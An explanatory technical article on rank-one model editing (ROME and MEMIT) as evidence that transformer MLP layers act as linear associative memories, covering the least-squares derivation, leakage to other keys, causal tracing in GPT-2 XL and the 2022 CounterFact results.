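# Rank-one model editing as evidence that MLP layers are linear associative memories

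## What does it mean to say that an MLP layer is a memory?

Rank-one model editing changes one fact in a trained language model by altering the weights of a single layer, without retraining. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. An edit can make a model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", ideally without changing its answers about any other landmark. The edit adds a rank-one matrix, which is the product of a column vector and a row vector, to one of the layer's weight matrices.

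ROME's rank-one update assumes that the MLP layer works as a memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns the second vector of a pair when given the first. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to test this assumption, and they presented its success as supporting evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what "memory" means, and the word can refer to at least three different claims.

### The layer and its two matrices

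A transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer adds to that vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of contributions, which researchers call the residual stream. The layer's attention part adds information from earlier tokens, and its MLP part (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part) adds a contribution computed from the token's own vector. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 layers.

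The MLP contribution has a simple form. With $x$ for the normalized vector that enters the MLP at some token,

$$m = W\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x).$$

The input matrix $W_{in}$ projects $x$ into a larger space, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately (in the simplest case, it sets negative entries to zero), and the output matrix $W$ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The input to $W$, $k = \sigma(W_{in}x)$, is the key, and the output, $Wk$, is the value. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which computes $k$ in a more elaborate way, but as *MuEdit* (2026), an editing method, points out, they still multiply $k$ by $W$ to get the value.

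Editing research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should supply the object. In GPT-style models, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the end of "Needle" can therefore identify the subject but contains nothing about "is in downtown". Whatever the layer adds at that point has to work for every relation that might follow.

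### Storing pairs of vectors in a matrix

The idea that a matrix can be a memory is much older than transformers. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modelled one group of neurons projecting to another. If each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends, then presenting an old input pattern brings back the output pattern that went with it, plus some noise from everything else in store. Kohonen (1972) worked out much the same scheme in *Correlation Matrix Memories*. For keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the memory is a sum of outer products, and recall is multiplication:

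$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^T, \qquad M k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

for keys of length one. The second term is what Kohonen called crosstalk. It vanishes only if all the keys are at right angles to one another.

Model editors usually cite the 1972 papers for the version they use, but it came a year later. In *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) stacked the keys as columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as columns of $V$, and looked for the matrix $W$ that minimizes the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. The solution is $W = VK^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. Recall is perfect whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, which is a much weaker condition than keys at right angles. When the keys are dependent, $W$ still minimizes the squared error.

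Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, two keys with a dot product of 0.6. For $k_1$, the sum of outer products returns the blend $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ instead of $v_1$. The least-squares matrix, with columns $v_1$ and $1.25\,v_2 - 0.75\,v_1$, returns exactly $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$. If we add a third key with an unrelated value, no $2 \times 2$ matrix can return all three values correctly, because a plane has only two independent directions.

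The same limit applies to real layers. An MLP with 4,096-dimensional keys can hold at most 4,096 linearly independent keys, but ordinary text produces a new key at every token, or over a hundred million keys in even a modest training corpus. If the output matrix is a memory of this kind, it must be approximate, with new associations using some of the same directions as old ones.

### One cell at a time, or the whole vector

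MLP layers are also memories in another sense, which was proposed earlier. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so the output of an MLP is a sum over its hidden units (its "neurons"), each contributing its column of the output matrix $W$ in proportion to its activation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each hidden unit as a memory cell. The cell's key is its row of the input matrix, which works as a pattern detector, and its value is its column of $W$.

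The per-neuron and linear-memory views describe the same arithmetic but use the word "key" for different things. In the per-neuron view, each hidden unit has its own key, which is a fixed set of weights. In the linear-memory view, the key is the whole vector of activations, which changes with every input, and no single entry means much.

Geva and colleagues tested their view on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 cells per layer. They sampled 160 cells, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every cell, and 3.6 on average. Cells in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", and cells in the upper layers to topics, such as television shows. This is decent evidence that input rows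 detect something, though a pattern needed to recur in only three of the 25 fragments to count, and only one person annotated each cell.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each cell's value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the cell's top fragment. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is thousands of times higher than chance (0.0004%) but still leaves most cells without a match.

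The layer's output usually depends on many cells at once. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells, and that in at least 68% of inputs the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it. In 60% of the cases where some cell did agree with the layer, the predicted word was a common one like "the" or "of". So if these layers store facts, retrieving one probably takes a whole pattern of activations, which favours the linear-memory reading over a one-fact-one-neuron reading. The results don't confirm the linear-memory reading, because they cover next-word patterns in general and not the recall of facts about named subjects. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the cell-by-cell decomposition to study which concepts individual value vectors represent.

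### Three claims that travel together

The first claim, (a), is that one can write to any matrix at a chosen key, which follows from algebra. Given a matrix $W$, a nonzero key $k_*$ and a desired value $v_*$, let $u$ be any vector with $u \cdot k_* = 1$. Adding the rank-one matrix $(v_* - Wk_*)u^T$ to $W$ gives a matrix that returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. This works even if $W$ is random and nothing has been stored in it. Describing a trained matrix as a memory is nearly as easy to justify. Plain gradient descent changes a linear layer by adding outer products of error signals and inputs, so the finished weights equal the starting weights plus a sum of key–value pairs, one for each training input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes this point for linear layers in general, so this property doesn't distinguish the MLP's output matrix from other linear layers.

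Claim (b) is that pretraining stores facts as key–value pairs in the output matrix, with keys representing subjects and values representing their properties. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) states this most clearly. The paper introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes thousands of facts at once. The derivation of MEMIT starts from the assumption that pretraining has set $W$ to the least-squares optimum for some existing collection of keys and values.

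Taken literally, that supposition can be empty. If the "existing values" are whatever $W$ currently returns, then $W$ fits them with zero error, as any matrix would, and the derivation goes through. (b) has content because it includes a claim about subjects and properties, for example that "Seattle" comes from the layer's output at the end of "Space Needle". This could be false, because the association might instead be stored in the input matrix or in attention weights, or be produced by many layers together, none of which holds it alone.

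Later work mostly assumes (b). *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) treats the output matrix as the only parameter that governs the mapping from keys to values, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the assumption to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. This work is evidence for (b) only to the extent that the edits built on it behave as (b) predicts.

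Claim (c), about location, rests on causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores single internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. From these results, Meng, Bau and colleagues placed factual recall in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well, so (c) identifies a region rather than a specific layer. They also found exceptions to the last-token pattern. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" made no difference.

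Claim (b) could be true and (c) false if the pairs are spread across the whole depth of the network. An edit can also succeed when only (a) is true. If later layers read the MLP's output at the end of the subject, a strong enough new value there will make the model output "Paris" instead of "Seattle" by overriding the old association without replacing it. A high success rate on the edited prompt is therefore weak evidence for (b) or (c). The edit's side effects are more informative, because the linear-memory hypothesis makes fairly definite predictions about them.

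| Claim | Prediction about edits | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | The new answer appears under any wording that gives nearly the same key | The new answer appears only for the wording used in the edit |
| (b) | Spill-over onto another prompt grows with the overlap between its key and the edited key | Spill-over bears no relation to overlap |
| (b) | Other facts about the edited subject run the greatest risk, since they share its key | Damage falls as heavily on unrelated subjects |
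| (b) | Facts under other subjects stay put even if the new fact implies that they should change | Implied facts elsewhere update by themselves |
| (b) | Interference builds up as keys crowd together, and new keys in unused directions cause none | Models fail after a few edits whose keys barely overlap |
| (c) | Edits work best in the middle layers, at the last subject token | Edits work as well in layers where tracing finds little |

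The second and fifth predictions are the most precise, because they follow from measurable angles between vectors. In the construction under (a), the edit changes the output at any other key $k$ by exactly $u \cdot k$ times its change at $k_*$, and we can compute $u \cdot k$ before running the edited model. The fourth is a prediction of failure, because a table of pairs cannot draw conclusions. Meng, Bau and colleagues have already reported one such failure, in which "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

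### Ways of editing and ways of scoring

Researchers write facts into models under three regimes, and results from one are weak evidence about the others. In single editing, they write one fact, measure the effects, and restore the original weights before the next edit, so a test on 7,500 facts involves 7,500 models with one change each. Batch editing writes many facts in one computation, which requires that no two requests contradict each other. Sequential editing writes facts or batches one after another into the same model without restoring the weights, so each edit after the first starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

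Papers on model editing commonly report three scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalization is how often it does so for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, also called locality, is how often it keeps its old answers to prompts that the edit should not affect. An editing method needs to do well on all three, since it is easy to raise one by lowering another. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on single false facts, efficacy reached 100%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

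Efficacy has two definitions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. Meng, Bau and colleagues used both. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. On CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements, it succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit changes "Seattle" to "Paris", and the edited model gives "Paris" 5%, "Seattle" 4% and "the" 30%. The edit succeeds by the CounterFact rule but not by the zsRE rule. For the same model and prompts, the CounterFact rule always gives a score at least as high as the zsRE rule, because the top prediction is more probable than every other answer, including the old one.

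Before any edit, GPT-2 XL happened to score 22.2% for efficacy on both benchmarks, but the two scores measure different things. The zsRE score is how often the model already gave the target answer, while the CounterFact score is how often it already preferred the false object to the true one.

Specificity varies even more with the choice of test prompts. CounterFact tests neighbours, subjects for which the old answer is true (other things in Seattle, if the edit moves the Space Needle), where spill-over is most likely. The zsRE test uses one unrelated fact. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL cut its specificity from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact, but only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE. An editor may therefore have an excellent specificity score on zsRE only because the test included no prompt that could expose the damage.

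## How does a rank-one edit write a fact into a weight matrix?

Any vector $u$ with $u \cdot k_* = 1$ gives a rank-one change that makes the output matrix return a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$. To edit a fact this way, an editor has to choose a key to represent the subject, a value to represent the new fact, and one of the infinitely many possible vectors $u$. ROME gets the key by averaging, the value by gradient descent, and $u$ from a least-squares argument. The method uses the linear-memory hypothesis mainly in that argument.

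### An earlier version for image generators

The least-squares argument comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), in which Bau, Liu and colleagues edited image-generating networks by treating the weights of one convolutional layer as a linear associative memory. The key was the feature vector at one location in the image, and the value was the pattern of features that the layer produces around that location. If a user pasted a tree onto a church tower in one generated picture, the edited network would generate trees growing from towers in new pictures too.

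Kohonen and Ruohonen derived the best matrix for storing a given set of key-value pairs. Bau and colleagues showed how to overwrite one pair in an existing matrix while disturbing the others as little as possible. They make a rank-one change whose direction depends on the key and on the statistics of all other keys, but not on the new value.

In a test that turned church domes into spires, an edit restricted to that direction changed 92% of dome pixels and barely altered the rest of the picture (a perceptual distance of 0.02). An edit that could freely change all the weights of the same layer changed only 81% of dome pixels and disturbed the rest far more (0.29). A rank-one change also removed the watermark text that one network had learned to draw. Of 1,000 images from the original network, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom, and after the edit none did.

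The image networks apply further nonlinear steps after the weights, so Bau and colleagues had to search numerically for part of the update. In a transformer, the product $Wk$ goes straight into the residual stream, so Meng and colleagues could use an exact formula.

### Choosing the key

To edit a fact about the Space Needle in GPT-2 XL, ROME takes the key at the end of "Needle" in layer 18, near the centre of the region that causal tracing had picked out. The state at "Needle" also depends on whatever came before it, so the same subject has a slightly different key in every text. ROME puts a number of short random texts $x_j$, which the model itself generates, in front of the subject $s$ and averages the resulting keys:

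$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

Meng and colleagues give two values for $N$. Their main text describes 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, while their implementation notes describe 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The exact number seems to matter little. GPT-2 XL scored 89.2 on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity) with either 20 or 60 random texts, and 86.1 with none.

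### Finding the value

The value has to make the rest of the network say "Paris". ROME finds it by optimization, without touching any weights. It runs the model on the prompt $p$, "The Space Needle is in downtown", replaces the MLP's output at the end of "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right).$$

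The first term falls as the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") becomes more probable after the prompt, averaged over the same kind of random prefixes. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the edited and original models' predictions on a prompt $p'$ of the form "{subject} is a", here "The Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still treats the subject as a tower. Meng and colleagues gave this term a weight of 100 and ran the optimization for at most 20 steps, stopping early if the loss reached 0.05. The whole edit, including the insertion, takes about two seconds on one GPU.

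The search doesn't use the vectors that the layer produces for things actually in Paris. It can return any $z$ that makes the later layers output "Paris", whether or not pretraining would have led the layer to produce such a vector.

The new value replaces everything the layer used to add at that point, including whatever helped the model recall the tower's height or architect. ROME relies on only the single prompt $p'$ to preserve those other facts, and this does not always work. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

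### Deriving the insertion

With $k_*$ and $v_*$ in hand, the remaining task is to change $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

This is ordinary least squares with one condition attached. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each output dimension:

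$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat W K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat W k_* - v_*).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero, and writing $C = KK^T$, gives

$$\hat W C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T. \tag{1}$$

The derivation then takes the trained matrix $W$ to be the solution of the same problem without the condition, which means that

$$WC = VK^T. \tag{2}$$

Subtracting (2) from (1) removes $V$, leaving $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. If $C$ is invertible, multiplying by its inverse gives the update. ($C^{-1}$ is symmetric, so it can move inside the transpose.)

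$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ fixes the multiplier, since it requires $Wk_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*) = v_*$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The column $\Lambda$ points from the old value to the new one, and the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ determines how strongly each key triggers the change. In the notation used earlier, $u = C^{-1}k_* / (k_*^T C^{-1}k_*)$. Multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change $u$, so $C$ can be either an average or a sum over the sampled keys.

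### Is the trained matrix a least-squares solution?

Equation (2) is an assumption about pretraining that MEMIT's derivation also makes, and Meng and colleagues state it openly. Training gives no reason to expect it, because gradient descent lowers the prediction error of the whole network and never fits a middle layer to a list of target values $V$.

Without (2), the edit is generally no longer rank-one. Equation (1) still holds, and it gives $\hat W = VK^TC^{-1} + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. The first term is the least-squares matrix for the stored pairs. If $W$ differs from it, the best edit includes the difference between the two, which would usually have high rank, as well as the rank-one term for the Space Needle.

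Some later work makes an even stronger assumption. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which develops a method for long series of edits, assumes that the initial weights return every stored value exactly. This is very unlikely to hold unless the stored values are defined as whatever the weights return, which makes the assumption trivial.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME can do without the assumption. They replaced the unknown values $V$ with the layer's present outputs $WK$ and minimized

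$$\|\hat W K - WK\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Equation (2) then becomes $WC = WKK^T$, which is true of any matrix $W$. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives the same update. On this reading, ROME changes what the layer currently does on a collection of keys as little as possible, given that one output must change. (MEMIT keeps this objective but replaces the strict condition with a penalty.) ROME's edit would be sensible for any linear layer, so the formula's success cannot show that pretraining solved a least-squares problem over facts.

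"Smallest" here means the smallest squared change in the layer's output, with every output direction counting equally. Weighting the directions by importance would give the same edit, even though later layers are surely more sensitive to some directions than to others. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Moir* that the weighting matrix $G$ drops out of the solution, because the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ already fixes the output change at the edited key. The collection of keys therefore affects the update only through $C$.

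### How much of the edit reaches other keys

The edited matrix multiplies every key at every token of every text, not only the key for "Needle". For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \ell(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \ell(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The leak ratio $\ell(k)$ equals 1 at $k_*$ and 0 for a key that the edit leaves alone. The edit shifts the layer's output for every affected key along the same direction, from the Space Needle's old value to its new one, in proportion to this ratio. The outputs for other Seattle landmarks with similar keys should therefore drift towards whatever $v_*$ represents. The formula is exact for the layer's output, but a small shift there may or may not change the model's answer, depending on the later layers.

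Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same coefficient while studying long series of edits and interpreted it geometrically. Multiplying each key by $C^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the keys, rescaling the space so that they spread equally in all directions. The leak ratio is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. It is zero exactly when the whitened keys are at right angles, even if the original keys are not.

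Treating a ratio near 1 as a sign that two keys are alike is a reasonable rule of thumb, but not a strict one. The ratio scales with the length of $k$, so it can exceed 1, and it can also be negative. It is also asymmetric because the denominator contains only the edited key, so editing fact A may disturb fact B more than editing B would disturb A.

The least-squares objective guarantees something about the total. Summed over the keys in $K$, the squared leak ratios come to

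$$\sum_i \ell(k_i)^2 = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} C\, C^{-1} k_*}{(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*)^2} = \frac{1}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*},$$

and no other choice of $u$ gives a smaller sum. A subject whose key points in directions that ordinary text rarely uses makes $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$ large, so its edits leak little overall. But the guarantee is about a sum, and an individual key can do badly.

### A two-dimensional example

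Suppose a layer has two-dimensional keys and its output matrix $W$ is the identity, so it returns every key unchanged. The memory holds four copies of the key $(1, 0)$ and one of $(0, 1)$, so $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. The edit should make $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$ return $v_* = (1, 0)$.

The old value at $k_*$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the required change is $v_* - Wk_* = (0.4, -0.8)$. Dividing each entry of $k_*$ by the matching diagonal entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.15, 0.8)$, and $k_*^T C^{-1}k_* = 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73$. The leak ratio is $0.15/0.73 \approx 0.21$ for the key $(1, 0)$ and $0.8/0.73 \approx 1.10$ for the key $(0, 1)$. If we ignore $C$ and use $u = k_*$, the ratios are the dot products of these keys with $k_*$, 0.6 and 0.8.

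| Key | Value before the edit | Leak ratio with $C$ | Value after, with $C$ | Leak ratio without $C$ | Value after, without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.6, 0.8)$, edited | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(1, 0)$, much used | $(1, 0)$ | 0.21 | $(1.08, -0.16)$ | 0.6 | $(1.24, -0.48)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, little used | $(0, 1)$ | 1.10 | $(0.44, 0.12)$ | 0.8 | $(0.32, 0.36)$ |

Both updates write the new value exactly. Using $C$ cuts the leak to the much-used key by about two thirds and lowers the total squared leak over the five stored keys from 2.08 to 1.37. But the little-used key's ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.10, so its output changes more than the edited key's output does, and almost none of its old value remains.

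The inverse of $C$ shifts the edit away from directions that carry many keys and towards directions that carry few. The leak does no harm if these little-used directions are empty, but if they hold rare, valuable associations, the edit damages them even though the total squared leak stays small.

The leakage in this example is also asymmetric. An edit at $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaks 1.10 to $(0, 1)$, but an edit at $(0, 1)$ would leak only 0.8 to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

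### Paraphrases depend on leakage too

An edit needs some leakage to generalize. A paraphrase, or the same prompt inside a longer text, produces a slightly different key at "Needle", and the new fact can appear there only if the leak ratio is close to 1. The same ratio measures spill-over at keys the edit should not affect.

This helps explain why the random prefixes are useful. The leak ratio is linear in $k$, and $k_*$ is the average of the prefixed keys, so the ratios across those contexts average exactly 1. The edit is a little too strong in some contexts and a little too weak in others. If ROME used the key of the bare subject instead, the edit would not necessarily be centred on the contexts in which the subject normally appears.

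The software that Meng and colleagues released differed slightly from their derivation. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that it used two different keys in the same formula, the prefix-averaged key in some places and the key from the original prompt in others. The denominator $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$ is positive for any nonzero key, but mixing the keys replaces it with a product of the form $\bar k^T C^{-1} k$, which can come close to zero and make the update enormous. Using either key throughout preserved far more of GPT-J's performance.

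Using keys consistently did not solve every problem. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined the facts whose edits had caused models to collapse under the original code. For these facts, the averaged key differs strongly from the unprefixed key, so the unprefixed key does not retrieve a value written at the averaged key, and efficacy on the plain prompt was low. Adding one of the editing prefixes to the start of the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but generalization in these cases still reached only about 17% on GPT-2 XL. The leak ratio predicts this when the keys for one subject point in quite different directions. Such differences are a problem for the idea that each subject has a single key.

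### Can a sample of Wikipedia stand for everything stored?

The derivation also needs $C$, the sum of $kk^T$ over all stored keys. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while reading Wikipedia articles from a 2020 snapshot. They used keys from every token, not only the last token of each subject name, so most of the keys come from words like "the" and "was". On the linear-memory account, the layer is not looking up a fact about a named subject at those words. The edit therefore protects a fact in proportion to how much ordinary text uses its key's direction, which may not match the fact's importance.

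Gupta and colleagues point out that $C$ is invertible once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as the keys have dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. The sample of 100,000 keys is large enough for that, but it has only about 16 keys per dimension, and the inverse depends most on the directions with the fewest observations.

A bigger sample of Wikipedia would not help with text that Wikipedia hardly contains. Kwon and colleagues compared sources of text on OLMo-2, a language model with a public training corpus. They wrote 2,000 facts into the 7-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version with MEMIT, which uses $C$ in much the same way as ROME, and varied only the text used to estimate $C$. With Wikipedia, the edited model solved 14.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 35.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With a sample drawn in the proportions of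 the model's pretraining data, it solved 23.8% and 48.5%, though the edits were modestly worse. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed little (52.7% with Wikipedia and 55.2% with the pretraining sample).

Even the pretraining data may be the wrong sample, because further training on instructions and preferences before release changes the text a model produces. Kwon and colleagues therefore used text generated by the model itself, starting each text from one random token because the model otherwise kept opening with phrases like "Certainly!" After 5,000 MEMIT edits in one batch to Llama-3.1 8B, a combined score over six benchmarks was close to zero with the Wikipedia sample and between 0.3 and 0.5 with the model's own text. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a very low score on one benchmark is enough to make it low.

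These experiments involve thousands of edits, and a single ROME edit would probably not measurably change scores on such benchmarks. Still, the damage was greatest in code and mathematics, whose directions get little weight in a Wikipedia sample, just as the edit damaged the little-used key in the two-dimensional example.

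## What did the first rank-one edits show, and do the results hold up?

Before editing any weights in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. This method changes a model's internal states but not its weights. They chose the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. In their case for the linear-memory account, tracing suggests where the model recalls facts, and the edits test whether a fact written there behaves like one learned in training.

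### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing runs one prompt three times. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter records every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which removes most of the information about the subject. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter resets a single state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that state.

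Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. On average, the model gave the right next token a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The total effect is the gap between the two, which is 18.6 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The indirect effect of a restored state is the part of that gap it recovers.

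Restoring a late-layer state at the last token of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject also had a large effect. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total.

Meng and colleagues then asked whether the MLPs or attention caused this effect. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention part did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring attention outputs in a window centred on layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

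Meng and colleagues got better evidence for the MLPs' role from a further test, in which they restored a clean state at the subject token but froze that token's MLP outputs in later layers at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change, so the early states help mainly through the later MLPs.

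Ten layers is about a fifth of the network, so these results locate a band of layers rather than a single one. Tracing alone also can't show what a restored state contains. The noise hides the subject's identity, so restoring a state could bring back "Seattle" because the state contains the city, or because it identifies the Space Needle and later layers supply the city.

The pattern is common in other transformers, but perhaps not universal. Meng and colleagues found a similar one in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with a larger role for attention in the first layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, report that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also traced a Qwen model, but found instead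 that the MLPs were dominant and early attention was secondary.

### The localized-storage hypothesis

Based on the traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector representing the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. In their account, these contributions accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

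Claim (c) comes from this mechanism, including the conjecture that any one of the middle layers could store any fact. The conjecture was based on earlier findings that swapping the order of transformer layers changes their behaviour little. It allows a test with ROME, which writes the whole fact into one layer even though tracing found no single MLP that mattered much.

### The 2022 results

To check the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues needed a test that a model could not pass by luck or by changing only its wording. Each record in CounterFact contains a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues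 expected these neighbours to lie close to Gazi University in the model's internal space, so that a careless edit would move their headquarters to Glasgow too.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 records. Fine-tuning adjusted the output matrix of one MLP by gradient descent, and a constrained version limited how far any weight could move. Knowledge Neurons finds a few hidden units that seem to express a fact and changes the weights attached to them. MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The scores for GPT-2 XL are percentages, and efficacy is scored by the CounterFact rule.

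| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every other editor failed on paraphrases, on neighbouring subjects or on both. ROME's edits carried over to nearly all paraphrases and lowered specificity by only 2.7 points. ROME did about as well on GPT-J, where generalization was 99.1% and specificity fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

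Fine-tuning and ROME change the same kind of matrix, and fine-tuning could reach any weights that ROME could. Yet fine-tuning damaged many more neighbouring facts, so the edit site alone does not explain ROME's result. ROME's restriction to a direction chosen from the key and the key covariance probably explains much of the difference. However, the layers also differed, because Meng and colleagues tuned the layer for each method. Fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL did best at layer 1, far from the region that tracing had picked out.

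The poor result for Knowledge Neurons fits the view that a fact corresponds to a whole pattern of activations rather than to a few units. The evidence is weak, though, because the method was developed on BERT, a different kind of model, and Meng and colleagues ran a reimplementation with its default settings.

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and both generalization and specificity peaked there in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Claim (c), about location, predicts this result. But the agreement is between averages, so it does not show that tracing picks the best layer for any particular fact.

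For comparison, they fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where tracing had found a large attention effect. The edited model completed the original prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it still described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, the same question produced "the symbol of Rome". The experiment changed both the editing method and the site, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the site.

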